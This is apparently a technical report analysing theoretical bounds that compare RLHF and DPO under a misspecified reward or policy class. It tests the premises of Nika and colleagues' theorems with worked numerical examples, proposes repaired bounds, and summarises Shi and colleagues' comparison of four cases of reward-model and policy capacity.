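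The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. (Training uses a sample of prompts, so this holds only up to an error of order $1/\sqrt n$.) Each of the other brackets evaluates one policy under two rewards, so the KL penalties cancel and only the difference in reward remains:

$$\mathcal{G}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[r^* - \hat r\big].$$

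The last step is to bound the error in the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues show that when the true reward is linear, maximum likelihood estimates its weights with an error of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, measured as the root-mean-square error in the reward differences between compared responses. The coverage number $\Lambda_R$ converts accuracy on those pairs into accuracy on the responses the policies produce.

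Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for any sample size above one, there are problems where choosing the response with the highest fitted reward leaves an expected gap of at least 0.1. They fix this with a pessimistic method that penalises responses with little data. Nika and colleagues analyse RLHF without that correction, so poor coverage stays in their bound as a large $\Lambda_R$.

For DPO, they assume that $\Pi$ contains the reference policy $\mu$ and that the policy features can reproduce every reward that the reward features can. The optimal policy $\pi_{r^*}$, which is proportional to $\mu\, e^{r^*/\beta}$, is then log-linear too. Call its weights $\theta^*$ and DPO's fitted weights $\tilde\theta$. The regularised gap is

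$$\mathcal{G}(\tilde\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^*}) \le \beta\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2.$$

The inequality holds because the KL divergence between two log-linear policies grows at most with the square of the difference in their weights.

The size of that squared difference comes from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They study choices whose probabilities depend on a difference in quality divided by a noise level $s$, and show that the best achievable squared error in the qualities is of order $s^2 d/n$. Maximum likelihood attains it. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the weights inside the logistic function, so the noise level is $1/\beta$ and the squared error is of order $d_P/(\beta^2 n)$. Multiplying by the $\beta$ in front of the KL divergence gives $d_P/(\beta n)$. (Nika and colleagues quote the squared error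 with a single $\beta$, but their final bound needs the square.)

At a fixed temperature, DPO's finite-data term falls like $1/n$, while RLHF's falls like $1/\sqrt n$. This doesn't mean DPO learns faster, because the two methods learn the same policy when the reward model and the policy encode the same class of rewards. In that case, the different rates come from how the proofs bound the error.

### The cost of the KL penalty

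For the term $D(\pi)$ in both bounds, Nika and colleagues prove that

$$D(\pi) \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}} \,\|\, \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) \le \beta K_\mu, \qquad K_\mu = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}} \,\|\, \mu),$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the policy with the highest true reward, ignoring the penalty. If it always produces one particular response, $K_\mu$ is the logarithm of 1 over that response's probability under $\mu$. In the three-response example this is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, it is about 13.8, so even at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound on $D$ is 1.38, more than the largest possible gap.

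RLHF can avoid this cost by lowering $\beta$, because $\beta$ doesn't appear in its finite-data term. DPO can't lower $\beta$ all the way to zero, since $d_P/(\beta n)$ would become infinite. Minimising $\beta K_\mu + d_P/(\beta n)$ gives

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{d_P}{K_\mu n}}, \qquad \beta K_\mu + \frac{d_P}{\beta n} = 2\sqrt{\frac{K_\mu d_P}{n}}.$$

With this choice, DPO's bound falls at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate as RLHF's, and the two bounds differ mainly in the dimensions $d_P$ and $d_R$. If the policy has many more features than the reward model, RLHF has the smaller bound.

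### Where the misfit enters the RLHF bound

Now suppose that $r^*$ is outside $\mathcal{F}$, but that some linear reward $r_{\omega^*}$ is within the mismatch coefficient $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of it on every prompt and response. This is Assumption 6.1 of Nika and colleagues, and their Theorem 6.1 then gives

$$G(\hat\pi) \lesssim D(\hat\pi) + \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}.$$

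The proof starts from the earlier bound on $\mathcal{G}(\hat\pi)$, which depends on the reward error $r^* - \hat r$, and splits that error in two:

$$r^* - \hat r = (r^* - r_{\omega^*}) + (r_{\omega^*} - \hat r).$$

The difference $r^* - r_{\omega^*}$ never exceeds $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ in absolute value, so its average under any policy doesn't either. The bound subtracts the average under $\hat\pi$ from the average under $\pi_{r^*}$. In the worst case these averages are $-\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, and the result is $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. More comparisons don't change this term because it involves no fitted quantity.

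Nika and colleagues bound $r_{\omega^*} - \hat r$, the difference between two linear rewards, by $\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}$, as in the realisable case. Doing so treats $\hat r$ as an estimate of $r_{\omega^*}$, but Gopalan and colleagues' projection result implies that maximum likelihood may approach a different linear reward.

In the three-response example, the linear reward with the smallest maximum error has a slope of 2/3. It gives the medium response 1/3 when it should give 1, and the long response 2/3 when it should give 0, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} = 2/3$. The term $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is 4/3, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. If the true rewards are instead 0, 0.1 and 0, the term is 0.13. The fitted slope still tends to zero, and the actual gap is about 0.07.

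An upper bound doesn't by itself show that RLHF has an error that more data cannot remove, since the true gap could be much smaller than the bound. The example settles this for one case, where we can calculate the gap directly.

### Why DPO has a second bound

Nika and colleagues' Theorem 6.2 gives DPO a choice of two misfit terms. Let $\pi_{\theta^*}$ now be the log-linear policy that best approximates the optimal policy $\pi_{r^*}$, and write $K_\Pi = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*} \,\|\, \pi_{r^*})$ for the divergence between them. The theorem states that

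$$G(\tilde\pi) \lesssim D(\tilde\pi) + \Lambda_P\frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \min\big\{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}},\; O(\beta K_\Pi)\big\}.$$

The $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ comes from an argument much like the one for RLHF. The proof replaces $r^*$ with $r_{\omega^*}$ when evaluating $\pi_{\theta^*}$, and again when evaluating $\tilde\pi$. Each replacement changes the value by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The remaining term is the difference in value between two log-linear policies under a linear reward, which Nika and colleagues bound by the finite-data term. DPO never fits $r_{\omega^*}$; the proof uses it only as a reference point.

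The other bound avoids linear rewards altogether. It starts from the identity $\mathcal{G}(\tilde\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_{r^*})$, which holds whether or not $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}$, and inserts $\pi_{\theta^*}$ between the two policies:

$$\mathcal{G}(\tilde\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{r^*}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

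The average comparing $\tilde\pi$ with $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the distance between the fitted policy and the best policy in the class. Nika and colleagues bound it by $\Lambda_P d_P/(\beta n)$, again carrying over the result from the realisable case.

The average that compares $\pi_{\theta^*}$ with $\pi_{r^*}$ is the approximation error. It would equal $\beta K_\Pi$ if the responses came from $\pi_{\theta^*}$, but they come from $\tilde\pi$. Nika and colleagues therefore use the fact that both policies are log-linear with bounded weights, so their probabilities for the same response can differ only by a limited factor. With $Y$ possible responses, they obtain the bound $\beta\, Y e^{2B} K_\Pi$. The logarithm can be negative for some responses, so this step needs more care than they give it. The $O(\cdot)$ omits the factor $Y e^{2B}$ because it doesn't depend on $n$, but for a language model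 the factor is very large, since $Y$ is the number of possible texts.

RLHF's misfit term is measured in reward, so it enters the gap directly, while DPO's is measured in log-probability and has to be multiplied by the temperature $\beta$ to convert it into reward. If the policy class misses the optimal log-probabilities by a fixed amount, the resulting error in reward therefore shrinks as $\beta$ falls.

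The paper is inconsistent about what $K_\Pi$ measures. Its main text assumes that the optimal policy $\pi_{r^*}$ is log-linear, in which case $K_\Pi = 0$ and DPO has no misfit term. The $\beta K_\Pi$ term is needed only in the appendix, which allows the optimal policy to lie outside $\Pi$. In the three-response example, $K_\Pi = 0$ because an unrestricted policy can equal $\pi_{r^*}$ exactly.

### Lowering the temperature as data accumulate

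The bounds combine as follows, leaving out the coverage numbers and other constants.

| Source of error | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | $\beta K_\mu$ | $\beta K_\mu$ |
| Finite data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Reward outside the class | $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ | The smaller of $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ and $\beta K_\Pi$ |

At a fixed temperature, neither bound goes to zero. More data remove DPO's finite-data term, but the terms with $\beta K_\mu$ and $\beta K_\Pi$ stay where they are. Nika and colleagues therefore let $\beta$ fall as $n$ grows. Setting $\beta = c/\sqrt n$ for some constant $c$ turns the DPO bound into

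$$\frac{cK_\mu}{\sqrt n} + \frac{d_P}{c\sqrt n} + \frac{cK_\Pi}{\sqrt n},$$

so every term falls like $1/\sqrt n$. This requires $K_\mu$ and $K_\Pi$ to stay bounded as the temperature falls. Nika and colleagues state the condition on $K_\Pi$ explicitly, and it is not automatic, because the optimal policy $\pi_{r^*}$ itself changes with $\beta$.

How fast $\beta$ falls also matters. If $\beta$ is proportional to $1/n$, the finite-data term $d_P/(\beta n)$ no longer shrinks. If $\beta$ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the bound still goes to zero, but only as fast as the terms proportional to $\beta$.

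To illustrate the sizes involved with made-up numbers, suppose $d_R = d_P = 100$, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} = 0.05$, $K_\mu = K_\Pi = 1$ and all the omitted constants equal 1. The falling temperature is $\beta = 10/\sqrt n$.

| Comparisons | Falling $\beta$ | RLHF bound, falling $\beta$ | DPO bound, falling $\beta$ | DPO bound, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
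| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The bounds are equal at 10,000 comparisons. With more data, RLHF's bound levels off at $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} = 0.1$, while DPO's keeps falling by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in data. But if DPO keeps its temperature at 0.1, its bound levels off at 0.20, above RLHF's. So switching from RLHF to DPO without changing the temperature would not give the vanishing error in the theorem.

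### How Nika and colleagues read the result

In the published abstract, Nika and colleagues say that RLHF "incurs a constant additional error" while DPO keeps a shrinking gap "by just tuning the temperature accordingly". They attribute this to RLHF having to learn a reward model before it learns a policy, so it cannot avoid that model's errors, whereas DPO optimises over policies directly. Shi and colleagues later also found that DPO does better than RLHF with unlimited data when only the reward class is too small.

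This claim is narrower than saying DPO is better. For realisable rewards, Nika and colleagues find that RLHF has the smaller gap when there are fewer comparisons than features, a condition they say is usual for large language models. They extend this analysis to sequential decision tasks in which each action determines the next state. They argue that a simple reward in such tasks often requires a complicated policy, so $d_R$ is much smaller than $d_P$ and RLHF does better.

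The theorem on non-realisable rewards assumes perfect optimisation. A separate analysis of gradient descent covers only realisable rewards, where DPO's bound gains a term of order $\frac{1}{\beta}(1 - \beta/n)^t$ after $t$ steps. Nika and colleagues note that convergence remains exponential when $\beta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. But the factor is then roughly $(1 - n^{-3/2})^t$, so with 10,000 comparisons the bound starts to fall substantially only after about a million steps.

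These proofs also depend on the policy being log-linear. If a policy is instead a table of probabilities, the gradient of the DPO loss can become arbitrarily large as a preferred response's probability approaches zero, and Nika and colleagues' smoothness arguments no longer apply. They list more general reward and policy classes as the first extension to pursue. The paper contains no experiments, and they call for a large-scale empirical study to test its predictions.

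## Which assumptions the theorem needs

The argument that RLHF keeps an error and DPO avoids it depends on five premises. Nika and colleagues state some of them and use the others in their proofs without comment.

1. If the true reward is outside the class, RLHF keeps an error of order $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, however many comparisons it gets.
2. The divergence $K_\Pi$ between the best log-linear policy and the optimal policy stays bounded as the temperature falls, so DPO's misfit term $\beta K_\Pi$ goes to zero.
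3. The limit $B$ on the size of the policy's weights can stay fixed while $\beta$ falls, so constants that contain $B$ don't matter.
4. When the class doesn't contain the truth, maximum likelihood still approaches the class member that the proofs use as a reference point.
5. The policy that DPO learns loses at most a constant multiple of $\beta K_\Pi$ because of misfit.

The numerical examples and repaired bounds below are new calculations made to test these premises. They do not come from the paper.

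### An upper bound does not prove that RLHF keeps an error

Theorem 6.1 gives an upper bound on RLHF's gap, and the true gap may be far below it. In the earlier example, a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response, and the reward model's only feature is length (0, 0.5 and 1). If the judge now likes long answers best, with true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, no straight line through zero fits the rewards exactly. The best line has slope 0.8 and misses the medium and long responses by 0.2 each, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} = 0.2$ and the misfit term in the bound is 0.4.

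With unlimited data spread equally over all three pairs, the fitted slope is about 0.99. The fitted rewards have the wrong spacing but the right order, and at a low temperature the order matters most. RLHF's gap is 0.006 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.00004 at $\beta = 0.05$. So a true reward outside the class doesn't imply a lasting error.

The first premise is true as a worst-case statement, where "keeps an error" means "can keep an error". If the true rewards are $0$, $a$ and $0$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, the best slope is $2a/3$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} = 2a/3$. The fitted slope is zero by symmetry, so RLHF returns the reference policy, whose average reward is $a/3$ where the best possible is $a$. The gap is therefore $2a/3$, exactly $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. So for every mismatch up to 2/3, there is a problem on which RLHF loses at least that much even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues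 likewise prove that a strict loss occurs in some environment.

### A bounded divergence assumes most of the conclusion

The misfit term for DPO, $\beta K_\Pi$, is the regularised gap of the best policy in the class, so no training method can avoid this loss while it stays in that class. This follows from the identity $\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{r^*})$, which Shi and colleagues also include among their lemmas. The identity holds for every policy, including $\pi_{\theta^*}$, the log-linear policy closest to the optimum. If $K_\Pi$ never exceeds some constant, the loss shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, but assuming such a bound amounts to assuming that the class contains nearly optimal policies.

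Restricting the policy in the original example, with true rewards 0, 1 and 0, shows what happens otherwise. Give the policy the same single feature as the reward model, so that the probabilities of the short, medium and long responses are proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta/2}$ and $e^{\theta}$. Finding $\pi_{\theta^*}$ means maximising the entropy of the policy plus $1/\beta$ times the probability of the medium response. Both are largest at $\theta = 0$, so the best policy in the class is the uniform reference policy at every temperature, and

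$$K_\Pi = \log\left(2 + e^{1/\beta}\right) - \log 3 - \frac{1}{3\beta}.$$

| Temperature $\beta$ | $K_\Pi$ | $\beta K_\Pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 65.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 665.6 | 0.67 |

As $\beta$ falls, the optimal policy concentrates on the medium response, and the restricted policy cannot do the same. The divergence grows like $2/(3\beta)$, and $\beta$ times the divergence rises towards 2/3. That is the same gap RLHF has in this example, and lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it.

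There is a simple reason why the temperature has no power here. If the reference policy is log-linear with weights $\theta_\mu$, the implicit reward of a log-linear policy is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \beta\,(\theta - \theta_\mu)^\top \psi(x,y) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

DPO's implicit reward is linear in the policy's features $\psi$, with weight vector $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_\mu)$. If the weights are unbounded, lowering $\beta$ rescales them but adds no new rewards to the class. Shi and colleagues parameterise both RLHF and DPO this way when they share one set of features, and find that the two methods have the same optimal weights and the same sample complexity.

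This also resolves the conflict between the main text of Nika and colleagues, where the optimal policy is log-linear, and their appendix, where it may not be. The optimal policy is log-linear exactly when $r^*$ is a weighted sum of the policy features, up to a constant for each prompt. The main text therefore assumes that the true reward is realisable for DPO but not for RLHF. In the appendix's more general setting, DPO's misfit term may not vanish.

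DPO needs slightly less than exact realisability. The policy class must contain policies whose average true reward comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. In the example with rewards 0, 0.2 and 1, a log-linear policy with length as its only feature cannot equal the optimal policy, but it can put nearly all its probability on the long response, so $K_\Pi$ is below 0.0001 at $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF with the same feature also finds the long response, so DPO has no advantage over RLHF here.

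A weaker comparison does hold in general. Theorem 6.2 requires policy features that can reproduce every linear reward, so if the weights can be large enough, $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy for $r_{\omega^*}$, the linear reward within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of the true reward. That policy has a regularised gap of at most $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ under the true reward. The best policy available to DPO, $\pi_{\theta^*}$, is at least as good, so $\beta K_\Pi \le 2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. Its gap therefore never exceeds the misfit term in RLHF's bound, although DPO may fail to find this policy.

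### Lower temperatures require larger weights

The difference in implicit reward between two responses is $\beta(\theta - \theta_\mu)^\top(\psi - \psi')$, where $\psi$ and $\psi'$ are their feature vectors. The theorem's limits on weights and features imply that $\theta - \theta_\mu$ has length at most $2B$ and $\psi - \psi'$ has length at most 2, so the difference can't exceed $4\beta B$. If $\beta = c/\sqrt n$ and $B$ is fixed, this bound shrinks to zero as the sample size $n$ grows. The preference probabilities that the policy can express then all approach 50%, while the judges' probabilities do not change.

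Even the example that favours DPO runs into this limit. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the policy has a separate feature for each response. With $B = 1$, the largest probability it can give the medium response is 63%, whatever the temperature, so the gap is at least 0.37. To represent the optimal policy the weights must satisfy

$$B \ge \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\;\frac{1}{\beta} \approx \frac{0.82}{\beta},$$

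which is 8.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 82 at $\beta = 0.01$. If $\beta$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, then $B$ has to grow like $\sqrt n$.

But then the hidden factor $Y e^{2B}$ in DPO's misfit term grows too. In this example it is about 40 million at $\beta = 0.1$ and over $10^{71}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The factor doesn't matter if $K_\Pi$ is exactly zero, but otherwise $K_\Pi$ would have to shrink exponentially in $1/\beta$ for the bound to remain useful. Fixing $B$ keeps the factor constant but stops the policy from approaching the optimum, and then $K_\Pi$ grows as in the table above.

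DPO's finite-data term has hidden constants of the same kind. Nika and colleagues write them out for sequential tasks, where the constants grow roughly like $e^{3B'}$, with $B'$ the corresponding limit on the weights. This growth looks avoidable, because the constants describe how flat the logistic loss can become, and that depends on the predicted log-odds, where $\beta$ multiplies the weights. If $B$ grows like $1/\beta$, $\beta B$ stays constant. The paper's analysis of gradient descent has $\beta$ in the exponent for this reason. The same fix doesn't work for the factor in the misfit term, because that factor comes from a ratio of two policy probabilities, which contains no $\beta$.

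The third premise is therefore false, but the conclusion can still hold if the optimal policy is log-linear at every temperature in the schedule and the limit on the weights rises as the temperature falls.

### Maximum likelihood can approach the wrong reward

The proof of Theorem 6.1 treats the fitted reward as an estimate of $r_{\omega^*}$, the linear reward with the smallest maximum error, but maximum likelihood approaches the KL projection, which can be far from $r_{\omega^*}$. In one example, a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and the reward model has two features. Half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between A and D, so none involve C.

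| Response | Features | True reward | Smallest largest error | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear reward in the fourth column is within 0.0099 of the truth everywhere, so $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is just under 0.01. But the data contain no comparisons with C. Maximum likelihood can match the comparisons between A and B, and those between A and D, exactly by giving the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. The weight of 1 then gives C a reward of 1, when its true reward is 0.

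At $\beta = 0.05$ and with a uniform reference policy, RLHF then produces C more than 99.99% of the time. The best response is D, so the gap is 0.5. According to Theorem 6.1, the gap with unlimited data is at most 0.02 for the misfit plus 0.07 for the KL penalty. All the theorem's assumptions hold if the policy has a separate feature for each response and the limits on the weights are large enough, so the bound is false as stated.

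More data makes the failure more likely. The standard error of the first weight is about $283/\sqrt n$, because A and B differ by only 0.01 in that feature. With 800 comparisons, the standard error is 10, so the estimate is almost as likely to be negative as positive, and RLHF chooses C about half the time. With 8 million, the standard error is 0.1, and RLHF almost always chooses C.

Poor coverage causes this error. An error of 0.01 between A and B becomes an error of 1 at C, because C is a hundred times further along the same feature. If the data included as many comparisons of A with C as of A with B, the first weight would fall to about 0.0001 and RLHF would choose D. The coverage number $\Lambda_R$, which is about 141 for the original data, can multiply the misfit as well as the finite-data term. In the paper's bound it multiplies only the finite-data term, so under that bound enough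 comparisons always overcome poor coverage.

One can repair the bound along these lines. Under $r_{\omega^*}$, the reward difference between two responses is wrong by at most $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so each preference probability is wrong by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}/2$. For reward differences between −1 and 1, the slope is also at least 0.197. Because the loss is convex, the projection can then differ from $r_{\omega^*}$ by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}/(2 \times 0.197) \approx 2.5\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, measured as the root-mean-square difference over the compared pairs. The coverage number converts this into a difference on the responses that the policies produce, which at most doubles it again because feature vectors have length at most 1. The misfit term becomes

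$$2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} + 5\Lambda_R\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$$

in place of $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. For the four responses with A–B and A–D comparisons it is about 7, so it allows the loss of 0.5 but says nothing useful. With A–C comparisons added in equal number, $\Lambda_R$ falls to 1.7 and the term to about 0.11.

DPO has the same weakness. The proof for DPO treats the learned policy as an estimate of $\pi_{\theta^*}$, but if the policy class is too small, DPO also approaches a projection that depends on the pair counts. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can reverse preferences, but their analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate at high temperatures, whereas Nika and colleagues send the temperature to zero. The projection result does not need this approximation.

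DPO can also fail at a low temperature when the policy has the same two features as the reward model. It fits the same implicit rewards, up to a constant, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it also produces C more than 99.99% of the time. The policy class contains an excellent policy, with a weight of 0 on the first feature and 10 on the second, that almost always produces D, and $K_\Pi$ is below one in a million. Neither a tiny $K_\Pi$ nor the alternative bound of $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ prevents this failure, because both describe policies or rewards that DPO's objective does not move it towards.

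With a separate feature for each response, the policy class contains the optimum, but the A–B and A–D comparisons give no information about C. If training leaves C's weight at its starting value, DPO chooses D and does much better than RLHF, but a policy that always produced C would have just as low a loss. So DPO needs comparisons that determine all the relevant weights, even when its policy class contains the optimum.

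### The last step for DPO mixes positive and negative terms

The final inequality in DPO's proof has a smaller fault. To get from an average over responses from the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ to $K_\Pi$, Nika and colleagues write

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}}{\pi_{r^*}}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\tilde\pi(y)}{\pi_{\theta^*}(y)}\;\pi_{\theta^*}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y)}{\pi_{r^*}(y)}$$

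and replace the ratio $\tilde\pi/\pi_{\theta^*}$ by its upper limit $Y e^{2B}$. This would be valid if every logarithm were positive or zero. But two different distributions over the same responses each sum to 1, so $\pi_{\theta^*}$ must be above $\pi_{r^*}$ for some responses and below it for others. In $K_\Pi$ the positive and negative terms largely cancel. In the average under $\tilde\pi$ they may not.

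An example with two responses shows how large the error in this step can be. Suppose $\pi_{\theta^*}$ gives them probabilities of 50% and 50%, $\pi_{r^*}$ gives 51% and 49%, and $\tilde\pi$ gives 10% and 90%. The example tests only the algebra, because a policy class this flexible could match $\pi_{r^*}$ exactly. The divergence is 0.0002 and the largest ratio is 1.8, so the right-hand side would be at most 0.00036 if the step were valid. The actual average is 0.016, about 45 times as large.

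The repair is to keep only the positive terms and bound them separately. The negative terms in $K_\Pi$ add up to no more than the total variation distance between $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and $\pi_{r^*}$, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to $\sqrt{K_\Pi/2}$. The positive terms are therefore at most $K_\Pi + \sqrt{K_\Pi/2}$, and if $R$ is the largest value of $\tilde\pi/\pi_{\theta^*}$,

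$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}}{\pi_{r^*}}\right] \le \beta R\left(K_\Pi + \sqrt{K_\Pi/2}\right).$$

In the two-response calculation, this allows an average logarithm of up to 0.018, just above the true value of 0.016. The right-hand side is still proportional to $\beta$, so the correction doesn't affect the rate if $R$ and $K_\Pi$ stay bounded. But $R$ can still grow exponentially with the weights.

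Bounding the average by the largest value of $\beta\log(\pi_{\theta^*}/\pi_{r^*})$ also avoids $R$. Up to a constant for each prompt, $\beta\log(\pi_{\theta^*}/\pi_{r^*})$ is the difference between the implicit reward of $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and the true reward. Measured this way, DPO's misfit is the same kind of fixed reward error as $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, and $\beta$ no longer appears as a factor that could make it small.

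### The claim that survives

Suppose judges follow Bradley–Terry with a true reward $r^*$ that is a weighted sum of the policy's features, up to a constant for each prompt, but not of the reward model's features. Suppose also that the comparisons determine all the policy's weights, that the limit on those weights is at least of order $1/\beta$, and that training finds the exact optimum. DPO's regularised gap then goes to zero at any fixed temperature $\beta$ as comparisons accumulate. For some true rewards of this kind, RLHF still has a gap of at least $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ with unlimited data, and the gap can be many times larger when coverage is poor. DPO does better here because the policy's features are richer than the reward model's. Lowering $\beta$ like $1/\sqrt n$ only removes the loss caused by the KL penalty, so that the ordinary gap also goes to zero.

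## How reward-model and policy capacity decide which method does better

In the theorem, DPO did better than RLHF because the policy could express something the reward model could not. If the policy is the more limited of the two, RLHF can do better. In a 2026 ICML paper, Shi and colleagues compare the methods in these two situations and when both classes or neither are limited. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry with a true reward $r^*$, and they judge policies by the penalised value $\mathcal{V}$.

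### Four cases with unlimited data

One example can illustrate all four cases. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies: a casual one, a formal one and a clumsy mixture of the two. Judges like the casual and formal replies equally and dislike the mixture, so the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy makes all three equally likely. Shi and colleagues use this pattern of rewards in their proofs, and this report adds the story about tone and most of the numbers below.

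The restricted classes have a single feature, formality, which is 0 for the casual reply, 0.5 for the mixed one and 1 for the formal one. A restricted reward model therefore always scores the mixed reply halfway between the other two, and a restricted policy always gives it a log-probability halfway between theirs. An unrestricted class has a separate parameter for each reply. The table gives the penalised value that each method reaches at $\beta = 0.1$.

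| Restricted class | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With no restriction, both methods find the optimal policy, which splits its probability between the casual and formal replies and produces the mixed reply about twice in 100,000 attempts.

If only the policy is restricted, RLHF still learns the correct rewards, and its second stage then searches for the best policy in the class. No policy in the class can make the mixed reply rare while keeping both the formal and casual replies common, but one can make the mixed reply rare by giving up one of the two good replies. The policy RLHF finds therefore writes formally (or casually) more than 99.99% of the time, and its only loss is the extra KL penalty.

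DPO must fit the comparisons using the restricted policy. Comparisons between the formal and mixed replies favour more formality, those between the casual and mixed replies favour less, and the tie between formal and casual favours neither. The loss is lowest when all three replies are equally probable. DPO therefore returns the reference policy at any temperature, and still gives the mixed reply one time in three, however bad that reply is.

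RLHF can never do worse than DPO in this case, because it has the true reward. Its second stage therefore finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest penalised value, and DPO's policy is also in $\Pi$. In the example, RLHF does strictly better whenever $\beta$ is below 1/3, but when $\beta$ is very large the KL penalty keeps RLHF at the reference policy too, and the two methods tie.

If only the reward model is restricted, the comparisons conflict in RLHF's first stage, and RLHF returns the reference policy, as it did for the judge who likes medium-length answers best. DPO reaches the policy with the highest penalised value, so in this case it is always at least as good as RLHF.

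Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the reward-model and policy classes represent the same rewards. This result holds even when neither class contains the true reward.

### A better fit to preferences can give a worse policy

The example with a restricted policy also shows why fitting comparisons is different from finding a good policy. A policy that always writes formally implies, wrongly, that the mixed reply is better than the casual one. This error doesn't make the policy's replies worse, because it produces neither of those two, but the DPO loss still gives the comparison between them as much weight as any other.

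Shi and colleagues derive which errors matter. Suppose the policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for every reward $r$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Changing $r$ to raise the penalised value of $\pi_r$ then has the same gradient, up to a constant, as reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_r}\Big[\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big) - \big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\Big]^2$$

with the sampling distribution held fixed. Maximum likelihood differs from this in two ways. It averages over the pairs in the dataset, where the ideal objective averages over responses that the trained policy produces. It also compares preference probabilities, which barely change once one response is clearly better. A reward difference of 4 already implies a preference of 98.2%, and a difference of 8 raises it only to 99.97%.

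When neither the reward-model class nor the policy class contains the truth, and one class contains the other, either RLHF or DPO can do better. Shi and colleagues give an example of each outcome, both with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

Suppose first that the implicit rewards include everything in $\mathcal{F}$ and more. In the example where DPO wins, the policy class contains every policy except the optimal one. DPO can still get as close to the optimum as one likes, while RLHF with the formality feature stays at the reference policy. In the example where RLHF wins, the policy is restricted to formality and the reward model is a single fixed function. At $\beta = 0.1$, this function gives the formal reply 0.1, the mixed reply 0 and the casual reply −0.1. These arbitrary scores fit the judges' preferences worse than a constant reward does, but they happen to favour one of the two good replies,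 so RLHF reaches a penalised value of 0.729 and DPO only 0.667.

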